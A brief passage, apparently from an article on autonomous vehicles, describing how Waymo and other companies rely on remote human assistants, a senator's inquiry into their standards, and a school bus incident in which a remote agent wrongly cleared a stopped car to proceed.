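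Remote staff also help the cars. Karpathy said in his interview that the companies had in a sense moved the human driver out of sight. Waymo says that remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found its programme in line with the industry's best practices. US senator Ed Markey (2026) investigated the companies' remote staff, found that their standards and qualifications vary widely, and asked NHTSA to look into it.

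The same mixture makes failures hard to interpret. In one of the January school bus incidents, the Waymo stopped behind the bus and set off again only after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present, so a network that did not rely on the agent would have done better.
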